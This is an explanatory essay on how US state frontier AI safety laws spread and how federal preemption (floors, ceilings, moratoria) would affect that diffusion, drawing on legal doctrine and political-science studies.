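# How State AI Safety Laws Spread and What Federal Preemption Would Change

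## State AI safety laws, preemption and policy diffusion: the background

Since 2025, three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to plan for catastrophes, publish those plans and report serious incidents. Congress has passed no general AI safety law. The White House and some members of Congress have instead tried to override the state rules through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Political scientists study how laws spread from state to state, which they call policy diffusion. If legislators take cues from other states, a federal law that removes one state's rule may also change what other states do next.

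The three states are California, New York and Illinois. California enacted its law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts any of these laws. In a framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House urged Congress to write a single federal rulebook, but the framework does not itself change the law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. They are preparing a long list of AI bills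 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Before the vote, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, though they think a federal standard could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

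### Why a state can regulate AI

State legislatures can write rules for AI companies without permission from Congress because states hold what courts call the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government can act only where the Constitution gives it authority, such as over commerce between the states. A state's rules can also reach companies outside its borders. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

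The Supremacy Clause limits this power by making federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binding state judges to it, whatever their own state's law says. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written by attorneys for Congress, describes preemption as a routine feature of American regulation. It shapes the rules for drugs, banking, air travel, car safety and other industries.

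There is disagreement about who can invoke the clause. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The argument is strong for presidents, since an executive order with no statute behind it cannot preempt state law. It needs a qualification for agencies, because Adkins and colleagues explain that a federal regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can. Congress must first give the agency authority to make the regulation, so EPIC's claim about agencies depends on whether any agency has that authority over AI.

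### How federal law displaces a state rule

If a state required AI developers to report a serious incident within 3 days, and Congress then passed a law giving them 15, whether the 3-day rule survived would depend on the wording of the federal statute. Where the wording didn't settle the question, it would depend on what judges inferred about Congress's purpose. These deadlines are similar to real ones. California allows 15 days, and the version of the Illinois bill that the state senate passed allowed 72 hours.

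Congress can write into a law which state rules it displaces, which lawyers call express preemption. If the federal law bars state reporting requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, the 3-day rule is preempted, even though a developer could obey both laws by reporting on day 2. The Supreme Court read that phrase this way in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), holding that federal law displaced California slaughterhouse rules that went beyond the federal ones. A state rule that also set 15 days would remain valid, and the state could probably let injured people sue for damages when a developer violates it.

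Small changes in a preemption clause's wording can greatly change which state laws it preempts. A clause against state laws "related to" incident reporting could preempt rules that merely have a connection with the subject, as the airline deregulation statute preempted a state's guidelines on fare advertising. A clause that applies only once a federal rule is "covering" the subject preempts less. Under the railroad safety statute, federal speed limits preempted state claims about a train's speed, but claims about poor warning devices at the crossing could proceed because federal rules did not "substantially subsume" that subject. For AI, a "covering" clause might remove the 3-day deadline but leave in place a state duty to keep incident logs.

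Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Judges infer that Congress meant to occupy a whole subject, either because the federal scheme is so pervasive or because the federal interest is so dominant. If they do, the 3-day rule is preempted, and so is a state rule that copies the federal 15 days. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court struck down a state law that made it a state crime to break a federal registration rule for immigrants, even though both governments required the same conduct. Courts are wary of this inference, and a long, detailed federal statute is not enough to support it. They are also more likely to uphold laws that apply to everybody. State antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines survived in a field that federal law occupied because antitrust law was not aimed at gas companies. That reasoning would not protect a law that singles out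 AI developers.

Conflict preemption comes in two forms. Under impossibility preemption, state law gives way if nobody can comply with both laws. A report on day 2 would meet both a 3-day state deadline and a 15-day federal one, but complying with both laws would be impossible if the federal law also prohibited any report before day 15. Under obstacle preemption, state law gives way if it frustrates what Congress set out to do. The 3-day deadline would do that if Congress chose 15 days so that engineers would investigate before they filed, but not if Congress only wanted an outer limit.

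Two car safety cases show how fine this line is. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued under state law that a car should have had a driver's airbag. They lost because federal regulators had wanted a mix of airbags and other restraints on the road. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal rule also let carmakers choose, here between types of rear seatbelt, but the state claim survived because the Court saw the choice as a minor matter of design and cost, with no significant federal objective behind it.

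The "presumption against preemption" favors the states. Under it, courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Adkins and colleagues show, however, that the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and that in 2016 it suggested the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for an end to obstacle preemption, which would help the states, but theirs was still a minority view in 2023.

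### Floors, ceilings, moratoria and savings clauses

Express, field and conflict preemption are the grounds on which a court finds that federal law has displaced a state rule. Members of Congress more often argue about how much state law to displace, and they use different terms for that.

| Design | Federal text in the invented case | Effect on the 3-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Floor preemption | Developers must report within 15 days; states may set shorter deadlines | It stands. Another state's 30-day deadline would give way. |
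| Ceiling preemption | Developers must report within 15 days; no state may demand more | It falls. |
| Moratorium | For ten years, no state may enforce a rule on AI incident reports | The state cannot enforce it for ten years. Unless Congress adds a deadline of its own, developers have none. |
| Savings clause, added to a ceiling | Nothing in this law affects state rules on incidents that injure children | It stands for those incidents and falls for the rest. |

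A moratorium differs from other kinds of preemption because it can remove state rules without replacing them. Congress came close to enacting one. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) analyzes Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation that the Senate struck out on July 1, 2025. Such a ban also raises a constitutional difficulty, because Congress may regulate private people and companies but may not give orders to states. The Supreme Court therefore requires that a preemption clause be "best read" as giving rights to private parties or imposing restrictions on them. The airline statute meets this requirement even though its wording forbids states to act, because the Court treats it as giving airlines a federal right to do business free of certain state rules. Lawyers defending an AI moratorium would have to find a similar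 right for developers in its text.

Savings clauses can be broad. A House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state rules aimed at AI model development for three years but leave alone state laws "of general applicability" and rules on how companies deploy and use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group. But a savings clause does not always prevent preemption. The car safety statute in *Geier* had one that preserved liability under common law (judge-made law). The Court relied on it to hold that the express preemption clause did not cover the airbag claim, but still held the claim preempted because it would obstruct federal aims.

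State and federal rules can also fit together without preemption. California's law lets the state's emergency office designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for the state's if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule, and meets its standard, then also complies with California's reporting rule. A state with the same provision and a 3-day deadline would have little reason to accept a 15-day federal rule. California's law expressly yields to federal preemption, and it preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

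### What counts as an AI safety rule

State AI laws range from rules on election deepfakes to rules on government purchasing. Three groups are relevant here. Frontier safety laws require developers of the most powerful models to plan for, disclose and report catastrophic risks. Chatbot safety laws address harm to users, particularly children, from AI companions and similar products. The third group covers high-risk automated decisions, such as those about hiring or credit. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, uses much the same categories.

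The frontier laws depend on two definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California text, which defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

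The threshold is based on the computing used to build a model, not on what the model can do. That makes it easy to apply, but it will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceeded it when Illinois acted, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

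- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

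The definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a "single incident," so it excludes an AI hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants over several years and a chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time. States that want to deal with those harms need other laws, and a federal statute that displaced only frontier rules would not affect those laws.

### Diffusion, and states that merely act alike

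Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choices affect the later choices of others. Researchers usually distinguish four mechanisms. In learning, lawmakers adopt a policy because evidence from earlier adopters suggests that it works. In emulation, they copy a policy because of who adopted it, without evidence of its effects. In competition, they adopt, weaken or avoid a policy because of how rival states' rules affect their own economy. In coercion, a higher level of government uses law, money or threats to change what lower governments adopt. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes something close to coercion, with states turning to companion chatbots as a safer subject for legislation because the president's executive order against state AI laws exempts child safety.

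States can pass similar laws without paying attention to one another, because the same models are on sale in every state and legislators everywhere read the same news about them. This is independent adoption, and a map of which states have acted is not enough to distinguish it from diffusion. To call something diffusion, a researcher needs reason to think that the later state would have acted differently, or at another time, if the earlier one had done nothing.

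New York's law shows how both can be present in one statute. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, so California's enactment cannot have prompted that vote, although the California bill had been pending since January. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amended version replaced much of New York's text with California's and adopted California's criteria for which models the law covers. New York also copied from the preamble, where California's legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The same sentence appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with "and" in place of "but".

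Copied wording is good evidence of contact between states, but it does not identify the mechanism by which a law spread. Illinois modeled its bill on the New York and California laws at the urging of industry lobbyists who wanted a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The companies' wish for one set of rules may therefore explain the resemblance just as well as admiration for California does. Learning from results seems the least likely explanation, because the Illinois Senate voted in May 2026 and the first public summary of incident reports from California's emergency office is not due until January 2027. Illinois senators could have learned whether developers tolerated the California law, but they could hardly have known whether it had made anyone safer.

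## Theories of why a law spreads, and what they predict under preemption

Several mechanisms could explain why Illinois copied from California. Researchers tell them apart by looking at which state acts next, how long it waits, what it changes in the text, and what evidence its legislators had when they voted. The effect of a federal override would depend on which mechanism is operating.

### How the four mechanisms work

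Learning should take the longest. A state has to pass a law and enforce it, someone has to measure the results, and lawmakers elsewhere have to judge whether they would hold in their own state. If a law spreads this way, other states should follow the states where it worked, correct the faults that turned up in practice, and lose interest if it failed. Volden and Shipan (2014), in *When the smoke clears*, found part of this pattern in laws on youth smoking. States were more likely to follow other states that had succeeded in limiting youth smoking.

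Lawmakers can learn about the politics of a law faster than they can learn about its effects. Shipan and Volden (2008) point out in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* that a legislator who only wants to know how to get a bill passed has all the relevant information on the day another state passes one. The law's effects may take months or years to evaluate. Legislators in a state that quickly adopts the same law may therefore still have learned from the first state, but the speed suggests that they learned about the votes and lobbying rather than the law's effect on safety.

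Evidence that a frontier safety law works could take a very long time to appear, because these laws aim to prevent events that are probably rare even without them. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year without a law and 0.5 percent with one. A decade without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent likely without the law and 95 percent likely with it, so legislators could learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the law worked. They would learn its costs much sooner. Unless incident reports or audits give earlier signs of benefit, learning from other states could be biased against these laws.

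Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching somebody touch it, and emulation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen 2017) defines emulation a little differently, by whether policymakers perceive a policy as appropriate. Under either definition, we should expect legislators to copy large or admired states soon after those states act, because legislators who wait will find other ways to keep up with the leaders.

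An emulating legislature has little reason to adapt the text. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) retells a well-known example in which ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. The errors suggest that nobody read the text closely, but the states may still have asked whether the law worked, because a legislature can copy the wording of a law it has good reasons to want.

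Under competition, a state's decision to adopt a rule depends on what it would lose by having the rule when its rivals don't. A city may delay banning smoking in restaurants until its neighbors do, because it could lose diners to the next town. The pressure lasts as long as the rules differ, and it can lead a state to weaken a law it already has. Competition can also encourage adoption when having the same rule as other states is valuable in itself.

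The fear of losing business to a neighboring state applies only partly to frontier AI. The state laws apply to developers based elsewhere, so a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin still has to comply with California's. But it can threaten to withhold a product or to build its next data center in another state. If competition matters here, states should react to their rivals for AI investment, whether or not they share a border.

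Congress coerced states into lowering speed limits and raising drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. The coercion theory predicts that many states will change their policies at about the same time, whatever their neighbors have done, or turn to subjects that the threat doesn't cover.

A threat of preemption can also speed up lawmaking. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which gave localities three months to pass smoking rules that would survive a new state preemption law. They passed 89, having passed only 16 before. A federal AI bill would create a similar incentive for states if it spared laws already on the books, but not if it displaced old and new laws alike.

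These mechanisms overlap, since other states may learn from a law, copy the state that passed it and compete with it, all at the same time. The law may also have no influence on them. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, modeled governments that know a policy's ideological position but have to discover how well it works. In one version governments learn from each other's trials, and in the other only from their own. The two versions produce such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. The best way to distinguish them is to look at how states respond to failure elsewhere, since a state that learns only from its own experience wouldn't drop a bill because the same law had failed in a neighboring state.

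### Why states may wait for one another

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that "a single courageous state may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory". Economists have since asked why any state would experiment first. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) began the formal work on this question with politicians who want to stay in office. A failed experiment could lose them votes, while those who wait can copy whatever succeeds.

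Suppose ten states would each gain 2 units of value from knowing whether an AI audit rule works, and a trial would cost the state that runs it 3 units. The free-rider problem is that no state runs the trial, because any state that did would lose 1 unit, even though the results would be worth 20 units to the ten states together.

Now suppose that one of the ten states values the answer at 5, perhaps because many AI developers have their headquarters there. It gains 2 by running the trial alone, so it will run the trial even if no other state helps. The other nine states gain 18 between them without contributing. If a federal law stops that one state from running the trial, it loses its gain of 2 and the others lose their 18.

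A second keen state can make a trial less likely. Each state would rather the other go first, because it would then get the full 5 without running the trial itself. If they can't agree on who goes, in equilibrium each runs the trial with a probability of 40 percent. Waiting is then worth 40 percent of 5, or 2, the same as acting. The chance that neither acts is 36 percent. Strumpf found a similar reversal in a more general model, where making an experiment more attractive to one government can reduce the total amount of experimentation.

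Strumpf compared the states with a central government that counts the benefits to everybody but has to apply one policy everywhere. The central government experiments more than the states if they are alike, because a policy that suits one probably suits the rest. It also experiments more if there are many states, because free-riding gets worse as their number grows. But states may experiment more when there are several new policies to try, because each learns more by testing something its neighbor isn't. AI regulation resembles this case, because legislators can choose among audits, incident reporting, liability and licensing, and nobody knows which works best. However, Strumpf measures the amount of experimentation, and more isn't always better.

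In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) question the assumption that a central government sets uniform policy, because it can also try different policies in different regions. With frontier AI, neither Congress nor the states can easily run a clean regional test. A developer generally trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training changes the product that people in Ohio use. Brandeis thought a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country", but other states share the risks and benefits of a state's experiment with such a rule.

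Ohio therefore has reason to leave the work to California, because it gets the knowledge and some of the protection anyway. The theory predicts that few states would pass frontier safety laws even if they all approved of California's, so a low count of state laws is weak evidence that California has had little influence.

Action by one government can also encourage others. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025) found that countries' efforts to cut emissions tend to rise together, whereas simple free-riding would predict the opposite. In the paper's model, one country's effort signals to others that a green transition can be worthwhile. California's law could send a similar signal if the AI industry there keeps growing under it.

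### When later centralization helps

In most of these models, a state chooses only whether to experiment. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad 2013; final version 2015) also lets states choose what kind of policy to test. Each of two states has a favorite policy, and other policies suit it less the further they are from that favorite. Each state picks a policy and decides whether to pay for a trial that might improve it. Once both see the results, a state whose trial failed can switch to the other's successful policy.

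The states would do best collectively by trying policies slightly closer to each other's preferences, so that both could use whatever works. Moderately similar states do the opposite. Each gives up its favorite policy for one just unattractive enough to its neighbor that the neighbor runs its own trial instead of free-riding. Very different states don't need this tactic, because neither has much use for the other's policy.

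Callander and Harstad work through an example in which a trial succeeds one time in three and costs a quarter of what a success is worth. Distance is scaled so that a policy 1 unit from a state's favorite policy would cancel the whole value of a success. For two states whose favorites are 0.3 apart, the model's equations imply that the best pair of trials would be about 0.17 apart, but that independent states would choose policies about 0.83 apart.

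A central government can reduce this waste by imposing one policy on both states after the trials. Each state knows that it may have to live with the other's policy, so it has more to gain from a success of its own. In the example, the prospect of a common rule brings the trials to about 0.56 apart. It also raises each state's expected net gain from 0.18 to 0.21, where a success counts as 1, even though forcing one policy on both states is itself wasteful. Andrews (2015), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the real case of Congress drawing on the Massachusetts health insurance law when it wrote the Affordable Care Act.

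The conditions for this result are narrow. In the basic model, later centralization can be better than permanent decentralization only if trials fail more often than they succeed and the states are fairly similar. The more states there are, the lower the chance of success must be. If *p* is the chance that a trial succeeds, decentralization is always better once the number of states reaches 1/*p*. With 50 states, that requires only a one-in-fifty chance of success. With three states, the number that now have frontier laws, the threshold would be one in three.

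A large enough benefit from having the same policy everywhere can reverse this, at least in the two-state version of the model. AI companies claim such a benefit when they ask for one national standard. In the model, though, the benefit goes to the states, so savings for developers would count only to the extent that residents share them.

The case against a uniform rule from the start is less formal, because Callander and Harstad's proofs only compare centralizing later with never centralizing. Their model assumes that policies have to develop locally before anyone can impose them nationally. In arguing against early uniformity, Callander told Andrews that states usually have good information about what works, and that an all-powerful central government would just do what it wanted.

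The theory therefore gives little support to a moratorium. States try harder in the model because a successful policy may become the national one, and a moratorium stops the trials without selecting a national policy. A ceiling that Congress enacts before the states have results has a similar weakness. Congress might do better to pay for experiments. In the model, decentralization reaches the best possible outcome, which centralization never does, if states that copy a successful policy pay the state that developed it a large enough sum. Federal grants to states that test AI rules might have a similar effect.

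### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after California's car emission standards, for the way a large market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere. Companies don't want to lose the market, and building one product to the strict standard may be cheaper than building two. Once they have paid to comply, they have less reason to oppose the same rule in other states, and may even want it imposed on their competitors.

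Whether this happens depends on the cost of treating one state separately. Suppose a strict rule costs a company $2 million a year to follow only for customers in California, and $12 million to follow for everybody. If maintaining a separate California version costs another $15 million, the company will follow the rule nationally, because $12 million is less than the $17 million total for serving California separately. If the separate version costs only $5 million, the company will serve California separately for a total of $7 million. It will leave the state only if its profits there are smaller than the cost of the cheaper option.

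Frontier safety laws are likely to produce a California effect. Once a developer publishes a safety plan, people in every state can read it, and testing a model before release protects users everywhere. Training a separate model for California would usually cost far more than complying nationally. Chatbot safety laws are easier to confine to one state, because a company can check where a user is and show a warning or ask for proof of age only where the law requires it. For incident reporting, a company needs one monitoring system for the whole country but can send the report to California alone.

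It is less clear whether a rule that is national in practice leads other states to pass their own laws. Such a rule lowers the industry's resistance, which fits the lobbying for a matching law in Illinois. But it also gives other legislatures less to gain from acting, because their residents already have some of the protection. A researcher who counts statutes could therefore find little diffusion where California has changed companies' behavior the most.

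### Why companies ask for federal law

Companies that would prefer no regulation sometimes ask Congress for it. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985) made this argument about the first major federal air pollution laws. Carmakers and the soft coal industry faced the threat of inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, so they sought a uniform federal standard to displace them. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) calls this "defensive preemption" and finds the same pattern in climate policy.

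Whether a company wants a federal law that preempts state laws depends on what it expects if Congress does nothing. Suppose complying with the federal law would cost it $8 million. If no state regulates, the company prefers no federal law. If two states pass different rules that cost $5 million each, the federal law is cheaper. But if the second state copies the first, its rule may add only $1 million, and the company would rather pay $6 million under the state laws. Companies should therefore want preemption more when state laws conflict than when they match. But a company may ask for preemption when only three states have acted if it fears what the next ten will do.

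A federal ceiling can make rules both more uniform and weaker, so it is hard to tell which a company wants. If the company would accept a ceiling as strict as the strictest state law, uniformity is probably its main aim.

Supporters of regulation may also go to Congress. According to DeShazo and Freeman, environmentalists and state governments sought federal climate rules to solve a collective action problem, spread the costs and help industries in their own states. DeShazo and Freeman say states have hit the "regulatory sweet spot" when both sides want federal action, and they expected climate legislation with a cap-and-trade system, in which companies trade a limited number of emission permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but it died in the Senate. Demand from both sides evidently isn't enough. With AI, the two sides also want different things, since a floor would satisfy most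 supporters of regulation and a ceiling would satisfy most companies.

Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, puts more weight on rivalry between states. Older, heavily developed states that were already moving toward regulating air pollution gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed ones. This motive is probably weaker for AI, because California's law already applies to developers based elsewhere.

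State laws might even make federal action less likely. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) distinguishes a "snowball effect", in which lower governments' laws build momentum for a higher government to act, from a "pressure valve effect", in which those laws relieve the pressure on it to act. Defensive preemption is a reason to expect the snowball effect. The pressure valve effect is more likely if voters who worry about AI feel that their state has dealt with the problem.

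### Predictions for a floor, a ceiling and a moratorium

Shipan and Volden expected any state law to reduce local lawmaking on the same subject, because it leaves cities with less to do. They expected preemption to reduce it much more. The same reasoning suggests that even a federal floor would slow new state laws. But states are more independent of Congress than cities are of states, so they may be more willing to pass laws that test the limits of a federal one. The predictions below concern rules on the subject the federal law covers, and "the moratorium" means one that sets no federal rule.

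| Mechanism | Observable signs | Floor | Ceiling | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Adoption follows results; later laws fix known faults; failures discourage other states | States can still test stricter rules, but nobody can test weaker ones | Little variation is left to compare | No new results; states start again with old evidence |
| Emulation | Quick copying of large or admired states, with few changes | The federal text becomes a model; states can still copy stricter leaders | Copying moves to subjects outside the federal law | Copying moves to other subjects and can resume as soon as the ban ends |
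| Competition | States wait for rivals, or weaken laws when rivals do | No state gains by going below the floor; stricter states still risk losing business | States compete through taxes, subsidies and energy instead | Same as a ceiling until the ban ends |
| Coercion | Many states change at once, or act before a deadline | States with weaker rules or none come up to the minimum | New laws largely stop, after a rush if earlier laws survive | New laws largely stop; some states may pass laws that start when the ban ends |
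| California effect | Companies follow one state's rule nationwide | A large state can still set a stricter national practice | The federal rule replaces the state's as the national standard | Strict practices survive only if companies want them or foreign rules require them |
| Defensive preemption | Companies turn to Congress as state laws multiply or diverge | Demand continues, because states can still go further | Demand falls; companies defend the ceiling against exceptions | Demand falls, then returns as the ban nears its end |

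## Studies of when states adopt each other's laws

Learning, emulation, competition and coercion should each produce a different pattern in the dates when states pass a law, and most statistical research on policy diffusion starts from those dates. The political scientist Jack Walker began this work in 1969 with a study of 88 state policies. For each policy, Walker calculated what share of the time between the first and last adoptions remained when a state acted, then averaged each state's results into an innovation score. If the first state acted in 1950 and the last in 1970, a state that acted in 1955 scored 0.75 for that policy, because 15 of the 20 years remained.

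Walker also thought that states followed leaders in their own region. To test this, he looked for groups of states that adopted many policies in a similar order and checked whether they were near each other. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) identified a weakness in this test. If one policy starts in Oregon and another in Arizona, they will reach the western states in different orders. The test could then fail to group those states together, even though both policies spread from neighbor to neighbor.

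Boehmke and Skinner (2012) write that other researchers, including Virginia Gray in 1973, worried that Walker's score mixed policies and periods that were hard to compare. Gray studied laws on education, welfare and civil rights, and followed the number of adopters over time. The number tended to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve. Gray explained the curve by contact between officials in states with and without the law. Suppose the number of new adopters each year is half the number of existing adopters, multiplied by the share of states still without the law. When 2 of 50 states have the law, about one adopts it that year, compared with about six when 25 have it and about two when 45 have it.

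The number of states with a law can follow the same S-shaped curve without any contact between states, if a few are ready for the law early, most in the middle years and a few late. The start of the curve also gives little idea of where it will end, because a law that will reach 40 states can look just like one that will stop at four when only three have adopted it.

### How event history analysis works

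Early studies often explained the date of a state's adoption by the state's characteristics in a single year, which made it hard to account for changing conditions such as an approaching election or a budget crisis. Berry and Berry dealt with this by borrowing event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a state adopts a policy in a given year if it has not done so yet. The data have one row for each state in each year, with a 1 if the state adopted the policy that year and a 0 if it didn't. A state drops out of the data after it adopts the policy, because it can no longer adopt it for the first time. Researchers call the states that remain the "risk set".

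A common version of the model gives the chance of adoption in a given year as:

1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx + cn)))

Here *x* is a trait of the state, such as average income, and *n* is the number of neighboring states that already have the law. The researcher estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the data. A positive *c* means that a state is more likely to adopt a law when more of its neighbors have it.

Suppose *a* + *bx* is −3 for some state and *c* is 0.4. With no adopting neighbor, the state's chance of adopting the law in a given year is 1/(1 + exp(3)), or about 4.7 percent. With one adopting neighbor it is 6.9 percent, with two it is 10 percent, and with three it is about 14 percent. If nothing changes for five years, the state has a 22 percent chance of adopting the law in that time with no adopting neighbor and a 53 percent chance with three.

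Researchers often report such results as changes in the odds, which are the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting. In this example, each extra neighbor multiplies the odds by about 1.5. When adoption is rare, the chance rises by nearly the same factor.

The estimate of *c* measures influence only if the model accounts for everything else that neighbors have in common. Farm states often border each other, so if they all want a crop insurance law, a model with no measure of farming will produce a positive *c* even if no legislator was influenced by a neighboring state. A lobbyist who works in several neighboring states can produce the same result.

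Berry and Berry applied a close variant of the method to lotteries, which 27 states adopted between 1964 and 1986. For an otherwise average state in an election year, they estimated a 1.3 percent chance of adoption if no neighbor had a lottery, 6.9 percent if three did and 23.4 percent if six did. In the year after an election, having three neighbors with lotteries raised the chance only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. Neighbors' lotteries seem to have mattered most when politicians already had a reason to pass something popular.

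The neighbor effect has at least two possible explanations, and Berry and Berry offered both. Legislators can learn how lotteries work from a neighboring state's lottery, and they may also want to compete with it because it attracts ticket buyers from across the border. Counting the neighboring states that have lotteries can't separate the effects of learning and competition.

### Four mechanisms in one study

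Shipan and Volden tried to separate these mechanisms in their 2008 study of antismoking rules. They followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000, tracking limits on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. They measured each mechanism separately and tested it first alone, then alongside the others.

| Mechanism | Measure | Change in a city's odds of adopting, tested alone | Tested with the other mechanisms |
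|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities that already have the rule | 49% higher for each 10 percentage points | 38% higher |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) increase | 26% lower |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the rule | About three times as high | 58% higher |
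| Coercion: state law | Whether the state has its own rule | 26% lower | 29% lower |
| Coercion: preemption | Whether the state bars or limits local rules | 94% lower | 94% lower |

The estimated effect of emulation shrank most in the combined test. The spread of the rule across the state, which Shipan and Volden treat as learning, better explained much of what had looked like copying a larger neighbor.

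They also checked how long each influence lasted by predicting adoption from conditions two years earlier. The estimate for emulation fell by nearly half and was hard to distinguish from zero. The estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter, and the estimate for preemption barely changed. This fits the prediction that emulation fades sooner than the other mechanisms.

Large cities also learned more from other cities than small ones did. Competition no longer affected cities above a population of about 147,000, and emulation no longer affected those above about 1.2 million. Preemption deterred large and small cities alike. If states behave similarly, small legislatures with few staff are the most likely to copy an AI law without studying it.

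The study's weak point is its measure of learning, which reflects only the opportunity to learn. There is no direct evidence that city officials examined results elsewhere. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by arguing that smoking rules worked and cities seldom repealed them, so wide adoption was a fair sign of success. Nobody can yet make that argument about frontier safety laws, so for them the same measure would show only that the laws were popular.

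The estimate for preemption is the strongest in the study. In an average year, a city without one of these rules had about a 1.5 percent chance of adopting it. Cutting the odds by 94 percent leaves a chance of about 0.1 percent. Part of this drop is a legal effect, since a city has little reason to pass a rule it can't enforce. The tobacco industry deliberately sought state preemption to counter increasingly strict local rules.

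State laws that did not preempt city laws also reduced city adoption, but by much less. They are the study's closest parallel to a federal floor, and the result supports the prediction that a floor would slow new state laws without stopping them. Because states are more independent of Congress than cities are of states, the figures are better evidence that preemption would have the larger effect than of how large either effect would be.

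Cities were, if anything, more likely to adopt smoking rules in states with many tobacco lobbyists. Shipan and Volden suggest that health advocates who expected to lose in the state legislature turned to city councils instead. AI safety advocates who expect to lose in Congress have a similar reason to turn to the states.

### Copying programs that succeeded

A better test of learning needs data on which policies worked. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) had such data for the Children's Health Insurance Program, which the federal government and the states fund together. He studied the changes states made to their programs from 1998 to 2001.

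The study used a variant of event history analysis. *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) explains the method for other researchers. Each row of data describes a pair of states, such as Ohio and Oregon, and records whether Ohio's policy moved closer to Oregon's in a given year. Fifty states make 2,450 pairs, counting Ohio following Oregon and Oregon following Ohio separately. The researcher can then examine which features of Oregon made Ohio more likely to follow it.

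Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered a program's costs and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies. If the same holds for AI, evidence that a rule works would persuade more states when the rule is cheap.

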